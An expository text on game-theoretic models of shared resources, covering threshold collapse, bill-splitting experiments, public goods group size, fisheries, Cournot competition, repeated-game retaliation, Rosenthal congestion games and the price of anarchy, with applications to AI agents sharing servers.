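Some systems work well up to a certain load and then fail completely. Suppose ten agents can each take up to 10 units, and each unit earns its agent 1 point if the total load is at most 70 and nothing if it is higher. If each agent takes 7, an agent that takes one more unit brings down the system and loses its own 7 points. It bears only a tenth of the total loss, but it has no reason to take the extra unit, which is worth nothing once the system is down. Together the agents earn 70 points, the highest total possible.

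The agents can also get stuck in an equilibrium where the system collapses, as on the server that completed nothing above 15 jobs. If all ten take 10 units and one stops, the load only falls from 100 to 90, which is still above the threshold. Such an equilibrium exists whenever the load would stay above the threshold no matter which single agent stopped. If the threshold were 95, one agent could cut back to 5 units, restore the system and earn 5 points.

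In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, Vahmian and Paarporn (2026) prove the same in a model with decisions on two levels. The players set how fast their populations consume a resource, much as an operator sets limits for many agents, while another population follows a responsible policy and helps restore it. If total consumption exceeds the rate of restoration, the resource disappears and every player gets zero. Infinitely many equilibria have this outcome, but there is also exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which all the players choose the same rate. In that equilibrium, the resource level falls as more populations join, but under some conditions it stays above zero even with a very large number of them.

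The collapse equilibria in the ten-agent example exist only because agents lose nothing when an attempt fails. If agents lost even a small amount for each request they sent, an agent that expected the system to fail would send none. All agents would reason this way, so the load couldn't stay above the threshold.

Fragile common-pool resource games, a related family of models, include such a cost. In *Controlling Human Utilization of Failure-Prone Systems via Taxes* (2018), each player divides one unit of wealth between a safe investment, which returns exactly what the player put in, and a shared resource that pays nothing if it fails. A player who is certain the resource will fail puts everything into the safe investment. *A Fragile multi-CPR Game* (Pelekis, Promponas and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier proof that this game has a single Nash equilibrium under mild assumptions. It extends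 the model to several fragile resources and proves that an equilibrium still exists, though there may be more than one.

So far every agent has known where the threshold lies. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 90, so that the average is still 70. At a load X in this range, the chance that the system survives is (90 − X)/40. An agent that takes xᵢ expects to earn

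xᵢ·(90 − X)/40

An agent gains by taking another unit as long as its own use, xᵢ, is smaller than 90 − X, where X is the total load. The ten agents therefore settle at about 8.2 units each, for a total load of 81.8. At that load the system has only a one-in-five chance of surviving, and the agents' expected total is 16.7 points. They could have had a guaranteed 50 points by keeping the total load at 50, the lower end of the range.

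Dilution returns under uncertainty because each agent weighs a sure increase in its request against a small rise in the risk of failure, and counts only the loss of its own 8.2 units. With twenty agents, each has less to lose, so they raise the load to 85.7 and the chance of survival drops to about 11%.

A narrow range does much less damage. If the threshold lies between 68 and 72, ten agents stop at 68, where the system is certain to hold, because each has 6.8 units at stake and the range is only 4 units wide. With eighteen or more agents, each has less than 4 units at stake, and they start to take risks again. Uncertainty about how much the others are using has a similar effect, since an agent can't tell whether the load has reached the limit without knowing both.

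### What people do when they share a cost

People who split a restaurant bill face the same incentives. With six diners, a dish that costs 30 shekels adds only 5 to the bill of the person who orders it. Someone who values it at 12 shekels will order it, and the other five pay 25 between them.

Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe (2004), in *The Inefficiency of Splitting the Bill*, tested this at a restaurant near the Technion, a university in Israel. They invited groups of three men and three women and tried not to seat acquaintances together. They paid each person 80 shekels (about $20) for taking part and told them the experiment was about emotions before and after eating. After reading how they would pay for the meal, the participants wrote down their orders separately and in silence.

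| Who paid | Diners | Average cost of a meal (shekels) |
|---|---|---|
| Each diner paid for their own meal | 24 | 37.3 |
| Six diners split the bill evenly | 24 | 50.9 |
| Each diner paid a sixth of their own meal, the experimenters the rest | 12 | 57.4 |
| The experimenters paid for everything | 12 | 82.3 |

Diners who split the bill ordered meals that cost 36% more than those of diners who paid for themselves, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. They ordered more even though 19 of 24 diners had said, before learning how they would pay, that they would rather pay individually.

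In the third treatment, a dish cost the diner the same as under an even split, but the others at the table no longer paid the rest. Diners who cared about their companions should therefore have ordered more than when they split the bill. Diners in this treatment ordered slightly more, but the difference isn't statistically significant, and with only twelve people, the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

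Diners ordered less when they had to pay even a small share of the cost. Lowering their share from the full price to a sixth raised the average order by 13.6 shekels, and lowering it from a sixth to nothing added another 31.4. Even then, they ordered far less than the whole menu. Each further dish is worth less to someone who has already eaten, so the linear game describes the diners' incentives better than it describes how much they order.

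A laboratory version with students from the same university gave a different result. Each participant chose to produce between one and nine units at a cost of 10 per unit. The first three units brought in 18, 14 and 12, the fourth only 4 and the fifth 2. A participant who paid the full cost earned the most by producing three units. When six people split the total cost equally, a selfish participant would produce five, since the fifth unit brought in 2 and cost its producer 1.67. If all six did so, they would earn nothing, compared with 14 each at three units. Participants who split the cost produced 3.42 units on average, not significantly more than the 3.17 produced by those who paid for themselves. The average was 4.67 when participants paid a sixth of their own cost and nobody paid the rest, so people held back when others would have had to pay.

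Gneezy and colleagues suggest that participants in laboratory experiments may misunderstand an unfamiliar task, or may believe that the experimenters want to test how fair they are. Either would make people look more cooperative in the laboratory than in a restaurant. They cite an estimate by the economist James Andreoni that about 75% of participants in such experiments cooperate, and that about half of those who cooperate are confused about the incentives. Their restaurant study is also limited because the diners were mostly strangers who ordered once and couldn't talk, whereas friends who eat together regularly can punish someone who takes advantage.

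Other field evidence is consistent with the restaurant results. Gneezy and colleagues also describe an experiment in Israel's orange harvest, where groups of four pickers produced 30% less when they were paid collectively. Elinder, Escobar and Petré (2017), in *Consequences of a price incentive on free riding and electric energy consumption*, found that tenants used about 25% less electricity when they paid for their own consumption than when it was included in the rent. Tenants whose rent included electricity paid nothing directly for using more, so this case is closer to the free meal than to the split bill.

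### Do larger groups hold back less?

Economists have studied the effect of group size mainly through public goods, which everyone in a group can enjoy regardless of who paid for them. In a typical experiment, each participant divides tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account pays its owner 1 cent. A token in the group account pays every member a smaller amount, and the marginal per capita return is this amount divided by the 1 cent the contributor gives up. Keeping a token is like taking one more unit from a shared resource, because the owner gains 1 cent and the whole group loses what the token would have paid its members. The marginal per capita return corresponds to c/N when b is 1, so the tragedy arises when this return is below 1 but the group's total return is above 1.

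Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten. The larger groups did worse when the return per member fell as the group grew. When the return stayed the same, group size made no clear difference. This fits the dilution condition, under which adding members matters only if it lowers each member's share.

Isaac, Walker and Williams then ran 87 experiments with 1,908 participants, in groups of up to 100, for *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (1994). Each participant received 50 tokens in every round, usually for ten rounds. Paying such large groups in cash was expensive, so most participants were students who instead earned up to 3 extra points on a course grade out of 100. Their rounds lasted several days, and if a student missed a round, the software put all their tokens into the private account.

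| Group size | Return to each member per token | Tokens others must give, on average, for one contributed token to pay | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.78 | lower than in groups of 40 and 100 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.26 | lower than in groups of 40 and 100 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.06 | higher than in groups of 4 and 10 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.02 | higher than in groups of 4 and 10 |
| 4 to 100 | 0.75 | 0.11 to 0.003 | no clear difference between sizes |
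| 40 | 0.03 | 0.83 | fell sharply over the rounds |

At a return of 0.30, the large groups contributed more than the small ones. Groups of 40 contributed even more in three sessions played for cash, so the course points don't explain the result. Groups of 100 contributed 30% to 40% of all tokens in the later rounds, even though 35% to 45% of the students had failed to log in and were counted as giving nothing. The students who did make a decision must have given roughly half of their tokens or more.

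The third column gives Isaac and colleagues' explanation. A person might contribute in the hope that others will follow, and gains if they then give enough to cover the loss from contributing. In a large group, each of the others has to give only a little. This fits the higher contributions at 0.30 and the collapse at 0.03, but it also predicts differences between group sizes at 0.75 that didn't appear.

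The dilution condition predicts that selfish participants would contribute nothing in any of these experiments, because the return was always below 1. Participants contributed anyway. The condition is better at predicting the direction of change, since groups of 40 gave much less when the return was 0.03 than when it was 0.30. Olson's claim that large groups fail more often holds if each member's share shrinks as the group grows, but the experiments don't support the idea that group size alone makes people selfish.

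Cooperation was also hard to sustain. By the tenth round, nearly 40% of the people in groups of 100 were contributing nothing, while between 15% and 20% still gave everything. In longer experiments with groups of ten, the average contribution fell from 57.5% to 6.8% over 40 rounds, and from 51% to 19.2% over 60. Participants in the longer experiments had played before and been given a sheet showing which choices earned the most and the least, so they probably weren't contributing by mistake. Contributions fell more slowly when more rounds lay ahead, which suggests that people give partly to influence what others do later.

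## Shared resources whose yield falls with use

In the linear game, a user gains the same from each unit however much the others take. But on a crowded pasture, as in Hayakawa's model, each animal is worth less as the herd grows. The standard model of such a resource assumes that the yield per unit falls in a straight line as total use rises.

### The falling-yield game

Let a unit yield 1 point when hardly anyone uses the resource and nothing once the load X reaches K. An agent that takes xᵢ units then earns

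xᵢ(1 − X/K)

One more unit earns the agent the current yield, 1 − X/K. It also lowers the yield of every unit in use by 1/K, but the agent loses only what its own xᵢ units lose. Its payoff therefore changes by about

1 − X/K − xᵢ/K

The agent keeps adding units until this reaches zero, which happens when xᵢ = K − X. The same condition holds for all N agents, so they all take the same amount and X = N·xᵢ. Solving for the Nash equilibrium gives

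xᵢ = K/(N + 1) and X = NK/(N + 1)

An agent's best response here is to take half of what the others leave, so no agent has a dominant strategy. With K = 100, an agent's best response is 30 units if the others take 40 in total, and 5 units if they take 90.

Together the agents earn X(1 − X/K), which peaks at K/4 when the load is K/2. At the equilibrium they earn only NK/(N + 1)². The best total payoff is larger by the factor

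(N + 1)²/(4N)

For K = 100, this gives:

| Agents | Each takes | Load | Yield of a unit | Total payoff | Best total payoff | Best divided by equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.33 | 22.2 | 25 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 0.091 | 8.3 | 25 | 3.025 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99.0 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 25 | 25.5 |

Two agents lose little by competing, but a hundred waste about 96% of what the resource could give them. As the number of agents grows, each takes less, but their total load approaches 100, the point where nobody gains anything. Only total consumption reaches a maximum.

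If the owner limits each of ten agents to 5 units, every agent uses its full allowance, and the load is 50, which is the best possible. So a log showing every agent at its limit doesn't prove that they are overusing the resource.

Dilution causes the result here too. With ten agents at the equilibrium, one more unit yields about 0.09 points for the agent that uses it and reduces the other nine agents' combined yield by about 0.82 points. The agent also loses about 0.09 points on the units it already has, which cancels the gain, so it adds no more.

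Each agent's payoff at the equilibrium is K/(N + 1)², which falls roughly as 1/N². If the agents cooperated, each would receive K/(4N), which falls only as 1/N. Gros (2022), in *Generic catastrophic poverty when selfish investors exploit a degradable common resource*, proves that typical equilibrium payoffs also fall roughly as 1/N² in a broad class of models, not just those with a straight-line yield. Total investment stays finite however many investors there are, but their payoffs collapse because returns and costs come closer to cancelling out as the number of investors grows.

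Gros also finds that a few "oligarchs" may exist, whose payoffs don't shrink as others join. A cost advantage can produce one in the game above. Suppose one agent uses the resource for free while the others pay 0.2 points per unit. With ten others, the favoured agent earns 6.25 points and each of the others 0.25. With a hundred others, it still earns about 4.2, while the others earn almost nothing each. The others stop expanding their use as the yield approaches their cost of 0.2, which still leaves the favoured agent a profit.

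Agents could also avoid the loss if they held certain beliefs about each other. Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design*, study a two-agent version with the same best responses, in which each agent takes K/3 although K/4 would be better for both. A coordinator gets each agent to believe that the other will always take exactly as much as it does. Each then expects to earn x(1 − 2x/K) and chooses K/4. As long as both do so, neither sees anything that contradicts the belief, but an agent that experimented would discover that it was false. If K = 100 and the other agent keeps taking 25 units, an agent that increases its own use from 25 to 37.5 units raises its payoff from 12.5 to about 14.1. The belief would be true for two copies of one model that received the same input and always made the same choice.

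### The same game in a market

In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot described firms that sell the same product and each choose how much to produce, knowing that the price falls as total output rises. If production costs nothing and the price falls linearly from 1 to 0 as total output X rises from 0 to K, a firm's profit is its output times 1 − X/K. Cournot competition is then the same game as the falling-yield commons, so it has the same equilibrium.

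Competition between firms, however, is usually good for society. When they produce more than K/2, the price drops and their customers gain more than the firms lose. When agents overload a server, their loss is waste because no one else gains from it, even though the same equations describe both cases.

Economists studying mergers in Cournot's model found that an operator with several agents can earn less by coordinating them. Suppose one operator owns three of the ten agents in the table. If its agents decide separately, they earn about 2.5 points in total. If it sets their use jointly, it becomes one player among eight and earns only 1.2. The three agents take less in total, which improves the yield, and the other seven respond by raising their use from 9.1 units to 11.1 each. With ten agents, joint control raises an operator's total only if it owns at least nine of them.

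In the linear game, by contrast, such an operator gained from restraint because the other seven agents were already at the maximum. Restraint therefore helps an operator more on a service where the others have reached a fixed limit than on one where they can increase their use in response.

### Open access in Gordon's fishery

So far the number of agents has been fixed, but under open access it depends on how many find it worthwhile to join. The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon analysed this case after a 1951 field study of the fishing industry on Prince Edward Island. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) recounts his finding that lobster catches had not risen in years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. There were too many fishermen, and they earned little.

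Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced such problems to the fact that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". Rent is the income left after paying for labour and equipment. A newcomer compares the cost of fishing with the average catch per boat. Part of the newcomer's catch is fish that other boats would have landed, so he adds less to the total than he takes home. Boats keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of a boat, which leaves no rent.

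His model has three main relations. The fish population shrinks in proportion to the catch, the catch is proportional to fishing effort times the population, and cost is proportional to effort. For example, let a boat cost 1 per season and let the first boat on an untouched ground land fish worth 4. With suitable values for the rest, E boats land fish worth

4E/(1 + E/100)

The fishery's profit is highest with 100 boats, which land fish worth 200 at a cost of 100 and leave half the original population. Under open access, 300 boats go out, land fish worth 300 at a cost of 300, and leave a quarter of the population. The last boat adds only 0.25 to the value of the total catch, but its owner keeps fishing because his own catch is worth 1, which covers his cost.

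In a starker example from the FAO chapter, boats share a fixed stock equally, however many go out. If the stock is worth 100 and renting a boat costs 5, twenty boats go out to catch what one could have caught. Programs that race to buy a fixed number of concert tickets waste effort in the same way.

In the falling-yield game, too, the cost of joining determines how many agents take part. With K = 100 and a joining cost of 1 point, nine agents join, and their total payoff of 9 points equals their total joining cost. If joining costs 0.01 points, 99 agents join and earn a total of 0.99. The agents' net payoff is zero in both cases, but far more of the resource's potential yield is lost when the joining cost is lower. AI could have this effect on services that relied on the time and effort of using them to limit the number of users.

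According to Parent and colleagues, Gordon wrote in 1954 that his model looked "pretty impractical" for managing fisheries, because nobody had estimates of the unfished population or of how strongly fishing depleted it. His equations also leave out time. The biologist Milner Schaefer added the growth of the fish population in a 1957 article.

### A stock that regrows

Time matters when today's use reduces tomorrow's supply. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two users, such as countries, who fish the same stock year after year. The stock is expressed as a fraction of its size without fishing. If s remains after one season, the next starts with s^α, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, for example, a remaining stock of 0.25 grows to 0.5 by the next season.

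Each country values a catch by the logarithm of its size, so additional fish matter less the more it has already caught. It multiplies the value of next season's catch by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which is closer to 1 for more patient countries. A country with a δ of 0.5 cares half as much about the next season as about this one.

Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, give a short derivation of the result. If the countries maximise their joint value, they leave a share δα of the stock in the sea each season. If each decides alone and takes a share λ, they leave

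1 − 2λ = δα(1 − λ)

The factor 1 − λ appears because the other country will catch a share λ of whatever one country's restraint adds to the next season's stock. Solving for λ gives

λ = (1 − δα)/(2 − δα)

The table shows the results for α = 0.5, once the stock has settled at a constant level.

| Discount factor | Who decides | Share of the stock caught each season | Stock at the start of a season | Total catch |
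|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | both countries jointly | 55% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | each country alone | 71% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | both countries jointly | 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | each country alone | 86% | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The countries take a larger share of the stock when they compete, and they end up with fewer fish. Impatience has a similar effect even without competition, because the benefit of leaving fish in the sea comes only later. In this example, two impatient countries that cooperate keep a smaller stock than two patient ones that compete. A depleted stock is therefore weak evidence of a tragedy of the commons unless the modeller knows how much the stock's users care about the future.

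*Fish Wars* extends the game to any number of countries and to coalitions among them. With ten separate countries and a discount factor of 0.9, the calculation above gives a catch of 92% of the stock each season, and the stock settles at about 0.08.

Amir and Nannerup find that if each country must commit at the start to a fixed catch for every future season, whatever happens to the stock, the equilibrium is as good as full cooperation. Neither country can take the fish that the other leaves behind, so each gets the full benefit of its own restraint. They suggest that a regulator could ask users for binding schedules instead of negotiating quotas. No user could gain by departing from its schedule as long as the others kept to theirs.

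The difference can decide whether a stock survives. If whatever remains grows by 20% between seasons and δ is 0.9, the stock grows by 8% a season under binding schedules. If the countries adjust their catches to the current stock, it shrinks by about 2% a season until it is gone. (The paper prints the two growth formulas the wrong way round; these figures use the corrected ones.)

Binding schedules wouldn't fix an overloaded server. The result holds only if one user's catch harms the others solely by reducing next season's stock. It fails if the catch also hurts them in the same season, for instance by lowering the price of fish, and a server slows down for other users immediately. An API quota doesn't fit the fish model either, because it doesn't regrow from what is left. The model may suit a volunteer-run open-source project if a flood of pull requests from agents makes some volunteers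 quit and those who remain have to recruit replacements.

### Repeated use and retaliation

Agents that meet repeatedly can respond to each other's past behaviour. Suppose ten agents repeatedly play the linear game with b = 1, c = 5 and a maximum of 10 units each. They agree to take nothing, and if anyone breaks the agreement, they all take the maximum in every later round. The threat is credible because taking the maximum is each agent's best response when the others do the same.

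An agent that breaks the agreement gains 5 points in that round and loses 40 in every later one. Restraint pays if the discounted losses are at least as large as the gain, which gives

δ ≥ (b − c/N)/(c − c/N)

With these numbers the bound is 0.5/4.5, or 1/9, and it rises towards a limit of b/c = 0.2 as agents join. Even very impatient agents could therefore keep such an agreement, and adding more agents would make this only slightly harder.

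This encouraging result depends on the linear game. In the falling-yield game, let the agents agree to share the best load of K/2 equally and return to the equilibrium for good if anyone takes more. The required discount factor is then

(N + 1)²/((N + 1)² + 4N)

| Agents | Lowest discount factor, linear game | Lowest discount factor, falling-yield game |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
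| 100 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| no limit | 0.20 | 1 |

In the linear game, each agent loses 40 points a round if the agreement breaks down, however many agents there are. In the falling-yield game with K = 100, an agent that keeps the agreement earns 2.5 points a round in a group of ten but only 0.25 in a group of a hundred, so agents in larger groups have less to lose from a breakdown. An agent that cheats still earns more than 6 points in the first round.

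Research on fisheries gives similar results to the falling-yield game. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, worked out when threats can sustain the best harvest in Levhari and Mirman's model. For two countries and α = 0.5, a discount factor of about 0.55 is enough. Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, allowed for more users and assumed that the others detect cheating after one season and then fish the stock down permanently. With low fishing costs and a slow-growing stock, cooperation could hold among at most 2 users at a discount factor of 0.9, 3 at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99. A faster-growing stock roughly doubled these limits because its users had more to lose. If one user had even slightly lower costs than the rest, the limit fell quickly towards two, since that user could still profit from a depleted stock.

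For AI agents, the discount factor also has to include the chance that there will be no next round. An agent that stops after ten rounds on average has a discount factor of at most 0.9, and one that stops after two on average has at most 0.5. In the falling-yield game with a hundred agents, the agents would have to expect about 27 rounds for the threat of retaliation to work. Operators usually remain in the game longer than their agents, so the threat works better if retaliation also hurts the operator's later agents.

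The threat also works only if the others notice the overuse, and the cheater gains in every round until they do. With ten agents and a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement holds in the linear game if detection takes up to 20 rounds, but in the falling-yield game only if it takes at most two. Agents sharing a server may see that it has slowed down without seeing how much each of the others sent.

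Even when everyone can see the overuse, they may not know who caused it or why. The scraper that hit GitHub in April, for example, used a huge number of addresses. A software fault can look like cheating, and faults become more common as the group grows. If each agent has a 1% chance per round of taking too much by mistake, permanent retaliation starts after about ten rounds on average in a group of ten agents, and after fewer than two in a group of a hundred.

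Retaliation by overuse also harms the agents that kept the agreement. In the linear game, retaliating against one offender makes all ten agents lose 40 points a round, so they would all gain by forgiving the offender. But if the offender expects forgiveness, the threat no longer deters it. A shorter punishment reduces this problem. With ten agents and a discount factor of 0.9, one round of retaliation is enough to deter overuse in the linear game, and four are enough in the falling-yield game. In the falling-yield game with a hundred agents, no length would be enough.

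Open access removes what remains of the threat. Hannesson was hopeful about a few countries sharing a fish stock within their own waters, but much less so about the high seas, where boats could fish under flags of convenience and no rule limited their number. Similarly, a newcomer to a public website has made no agreement with the agents already there. If those agents hold back to preserve the service, newcomers have more reason to join.

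## Choosing among congested resources: Rosenthal's model and the size of the loss

An agent sharing a single pasture or quota only decides how much to take. When several servers offer the same service, it must also decide where to send its work, and a congestion game models that choice.

### What defines a congestion game

Rosenthal's model has four ingredients:

- a number of agents, N
- a number of resources, such as servers or network links
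- for each agent, a list of allowed sets of resources, from which it picks one
- for each resource r, a delay d_r(k) that every user of r suffers when k agents use it

An agent's cost is the sum of the delays on the resources in its set. If it needs a search service and a machine to run code on, each allowed set contains one of each, and its cost is the sum of the two waits. If it needs only one server, each set contains a single resource.

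Every agent therefore adds the same amount of congestion to a resource, and all its users face the same delay. The delay doesn't have to rise with the number of users, and may even fall on a server that stores earlier answers for reuse.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

The proof that such a game has an equilibrium relies on a potential function, a single number for the whole game that changes by exactly as much as the cost of any agent that switches alone. If n_r agents use resource r, the potential is

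Φ = Σ_r [d_r(1) + d_r(2) + … + d_r(n_r)]

We can picture the agents arriving at each resource one at a time, and recording the delay each finds on arrival. The potential is the sum of these delays over all resources.

Suppose one agent switches to another set while everyone else stays put.

1. If a resource is in both its old and its new set, the number of users there stays the same. Neither the agent's delay nor the potential changes.
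2. On a resource that it leaves, the sum in brackets loses its last term, d_r(n_r). This is exactly the delay that the agent suffered there.
3. On a resource that it joins, the sum gains the term d_r(n_r + 1), which is exactly the delay that the agent now suffers.
4. The potential therefore changes by the agent's new cost minus its old cost.

There are finitely many ways to assign agents to sets, so at least one assignment has the lowest potential. No agent can lower its own cost by switching alone from that assignment, because the switch would also lower the potential, which is already at its minimum. The assignment is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which no agent has to randomise.

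The proof also shows how agents can find an equilibrium. If they move one at a time, and only when moving lowers their own cost, the potential falls with every move. They never return to an earlier assignment, so they eventually stop. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) uses this property to coordinate machines that know nothing about the overall plan. The machines take turns in a fixed order, each choosing its best response, and reach an equilibrium after finitely many rounds.

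### A selfish move that raises the total

Four agents each have one job and choose between two servers. On server A, the delay in minutes equals the number of agents there. On server B, it is always 4 minutes.

| Agents on A | Agents on B | Delay on A | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | – | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 10 |

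The total waiting time is lowest when two agents use each server, but that split isn't stable. An agent on B waits 4 minutes and would wait only 3 on A, so it switches. The potential falls by 1, the number of minutes the agent saves. The two agents already on A each wait a minute longer, so the total rises from 12 minutes to 13.

The last agent on B would wait 4 minutes on either server, so it gains nothing by switching, and both 3–1 and 4–0 are equilibria. In 4–0, the worse of the two, the agents' total wait is a third longer than necessary.

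Any two agents on A each delay the other by a minute. The total includes both minutes, but the potential includes only one, because an agent that switches considers only its own wait.

This causes no loss in the earlier ten-agent example, where the wait on the fast server equalled the number of users and the wait on the slow one was twice that. Nearly all of the delay on both servers came from congestion, so the potential understated both delays by about half and was lowest at the same 7–3 split as the total. In the four-agent example, B has no congestion, so the potential understates only the delay on A, and too many agents choose A.

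### Where the theorem stops helping

The proof requires agents to move one at a time. Suppose all ten agents in the earlier example start on the slow server and wait 20 minutes. Each sees that it would wait only 1 minute on the empty fast server, so all ten move at once and wait 10 minutes there. A lone agent would now wait only 2 minutes on the empty slow server, so they all move back. They can repeat this forever, although the best split would give them an average wait of under 7 minutes. AI agents that react to the same status page at the same moment could behave this way. Taking turns prevents this, and Paccagnan and Marden note that picking the next agent at random also works, with probability 1.

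*Potential Games* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the Barcelona School of Informatics (FIB), points out that reaching an equilibrium can also take a long time. When each of N agents needs only one of R servers, however, the agents stop after at most N²R improving moves, or 200 for ten agents and two servers. There are at most N·R different delay values, and replacing each delay by its rank, from shortest to longest, doesn't change which moves are improvements. The potential calculated from these ranks is a sum of N whole numbers, none larger than N·R, and every improving move lowers it by at least 1.

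This argument fails when agents need several resources at once, because replacing values with their ranks can change which of two sums is larger. In some of these games, the number of improving moves can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion games with player-specific payoff functions*, studied agents that each pick one resource and always do worse as more agents join them, but by amounts that differ from agent to agent. These games still have an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, but agents that take turns choosing their best responses may cycle without reaching one. From any starting point, at least one sequence of best responses does lead to an equilibrium, so whether the agents settle can depend on the order in which they move.

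If some agents prefer to share a resource, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose one agent runs faster on a shared server because it can reuse stored answers, while another runs slower because of the extra load. With two identical servers, the second agent switches whenever they share one, and the first then follows it.

Agents that put different loads on a server can cause the same trouble. Suppose a light agent has one job and a heavy agent has two. Servers P1 and P2 have no delay with one job and a delay of 2 minutes with two or three jobs. Servers Q1 and Q2 have no delay with up to two jobs and a delay of 1 minute with three. The light agent needs either P1 and Q1 or P2 and Q2, and the heavy agent needs either P1 and Q2 or P2 and Q1. Each agent sends all its jobs through both servers in the pair it chooses.

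| Light agent uses | Heavy agent uses | Light agent waits | Heavy agent waits | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and Q1 | P1 and Q2 | 2 | 2 | the light agent |
| P2 and Q2 | P1 and Q2 | 1 | 3 | the heavy agent |
| P2 and Q2 | P2 and Q1 | 2 | 2 | the light agent |
| P1 and Q1 | P2 and Q1 | 1 | 3 | the heavy agent |

These are all the possible combinations, and in each one an agent wants to switch. The heavy agent's switch from the fourth leads back to the first. The sudden jumps in delay are essential, because if every delay rose in a straight line with the load, an equilibrium would exist even for agents of different sizes. AI agents often differ greatly in how much work they send, and servers near their limit slow down abruptly, so a modeller shouldn't assume that a stable split exists.

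### Deciding how much and where in one model

A congestion game usually treats the total amount of work as fixed. If agents can also stay out, the total amount they use depends on their choices.

Suppose B now stands for not sending the job, a job is worth 4 points to its agent, and each minute of waiting subtracts 1 point. An agent that doesn't send its job then loses 4 points, just as it did with server B, so the table still applies. If two agents use A, each gains 2 points, for a total of 4. The total gain is 3 with three users and zero with four. As in Gordon's fishery, agents can keep joining until nobody gains anything.

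The total cost of the worst equilibrium is a third higher than that of the best outcome, but the worst equilibrium loses all of the net gain that the best outcome would produce. Both figures describe the same four agents on the same server, so a claim that selfish choice causes a loss of "at most a third" means little unless we know what it is a third of.

The two models also differ in who bears the harm. In a congestion game, an agent can avoid a crowded server's delay by staying away, and the delay drives some users to do so, which limits congestion. In Hardin's linear game, an agent that takes nothing still loses c/N for every unit the others take. The congestion game fits if overloading a power supply only slows down the machines connected to it, but Hardin's game fits better if the overload blacks out the whole district.

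Yet Hardin's linear game also has a potential. One more unit changes an agent's payoff by b − c/N, whatever the others do, and changes (b − c/N)·X by the same amount. (With payoffs instead of costs, agents try to raise the potential.) Monderer and Shapley, who introduced the term "potential game" in a 1996 paper, proved that every finite game with such a function is equivalent to some congestion game. A linear commons in which agents take whole units must therefore be equivalent to a congestion game.

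Hardin's game can be written as a congestion game, but the construction is rather artificial. Suppose each agent either takes one unit or abstains. For every pair of agents i and j, the construction adds a resource that i always uses and that j uses only when it abstains. This resource has a cost of c/N for a lone user and no cost when two agents use it, so i bears its share of the harm when j takes a unit. A second resource with the roles reversed does the same for j when i takes a unit. One more resource, used by every agent that takes a unit, has a constant cost of c/N − b, which is negative when b exceeds c/N. Ten agents require 91 resources, none of which corresponds to a real server. Each agent's total cost is then exactly the same as in Hardin's game.

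The equivalence is still useful, because the potential shows how much of the harm selfish agents take into account. Consider the game with a squared penalty, λ(X − C)², shared equally by all N agents. Above capacity, their total payoff is

bX − λ(X − C)²

while the potential is

bX − λ(X − C)²/N

Selfish agents therefore act like a planner who counts only 1/N of the harm, which is a tenth of it when there are ten agents. This is dilution, expressed for the whole group instead of one agent. On server A, by contrast, the potential includes half of the delay that agents cause each other, however many agents there are.

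In the falling-yield game, the potential also includes half of the harm that agents do to each other, yet a hundred agents still waste almost everything the resource could give them. Even counting half of the harm can lead to a loss this large when the harm uses up most of the gain.

### How large the loss can be

The usual measure of the loss is the price of anarchy, the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The classic example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou's 1920 discussion of two competing roads. In a modern version, a large number of users choose between two routes. One always takes 60 minutes. The other takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of users on it, or 30 minutes if half of them choose it.

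The second route never takes longer than the first, so all users choose it and need 60 minutes each. If half of them took the first route instead, the average would be 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. The better outcome isn't stable because users on the first route would need 60 minutes while the others needed 30, so they would have a reason to switch.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, studied networks in which each user takes the quickest path available, given the congestion caused by everyone else. They proved that if delays rise linearly and each user is too small to affect the delay alone, the ratio never exceeds the 4/3 found in Pigou's example, however large or complicated the network.

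For a short proof, let x_r be the traffic on resource r at the equilibrium, y_r the traffic there under any other plan, and d_r(x) = a_r·x + b_r the delay, where a_r and b_r are nonnegative.

1. At the equilibrium, no user has a quicker path. If delays stayed frozen at their equilibrium levels, sending the traffic according to the other plan would therefore take at least as long in total: Σ x_r·d_r(x_r) ≤ Σ y_r·d_r(x_r).
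2. The right side exceeds the other plan's true total by Σ a_r·y_r(x_r − y_r). Since y(x − y) is never more than x²/4, this excess is at most a quarter of Σ a_r·x_r², and so at most a quarter of the equilibrium total.
3. The equilibrium total is therefore no more than the other plan's total plus a quarter of itself. Subtracting that quarter and dividing by 3/4 gives the bound of 4/3.

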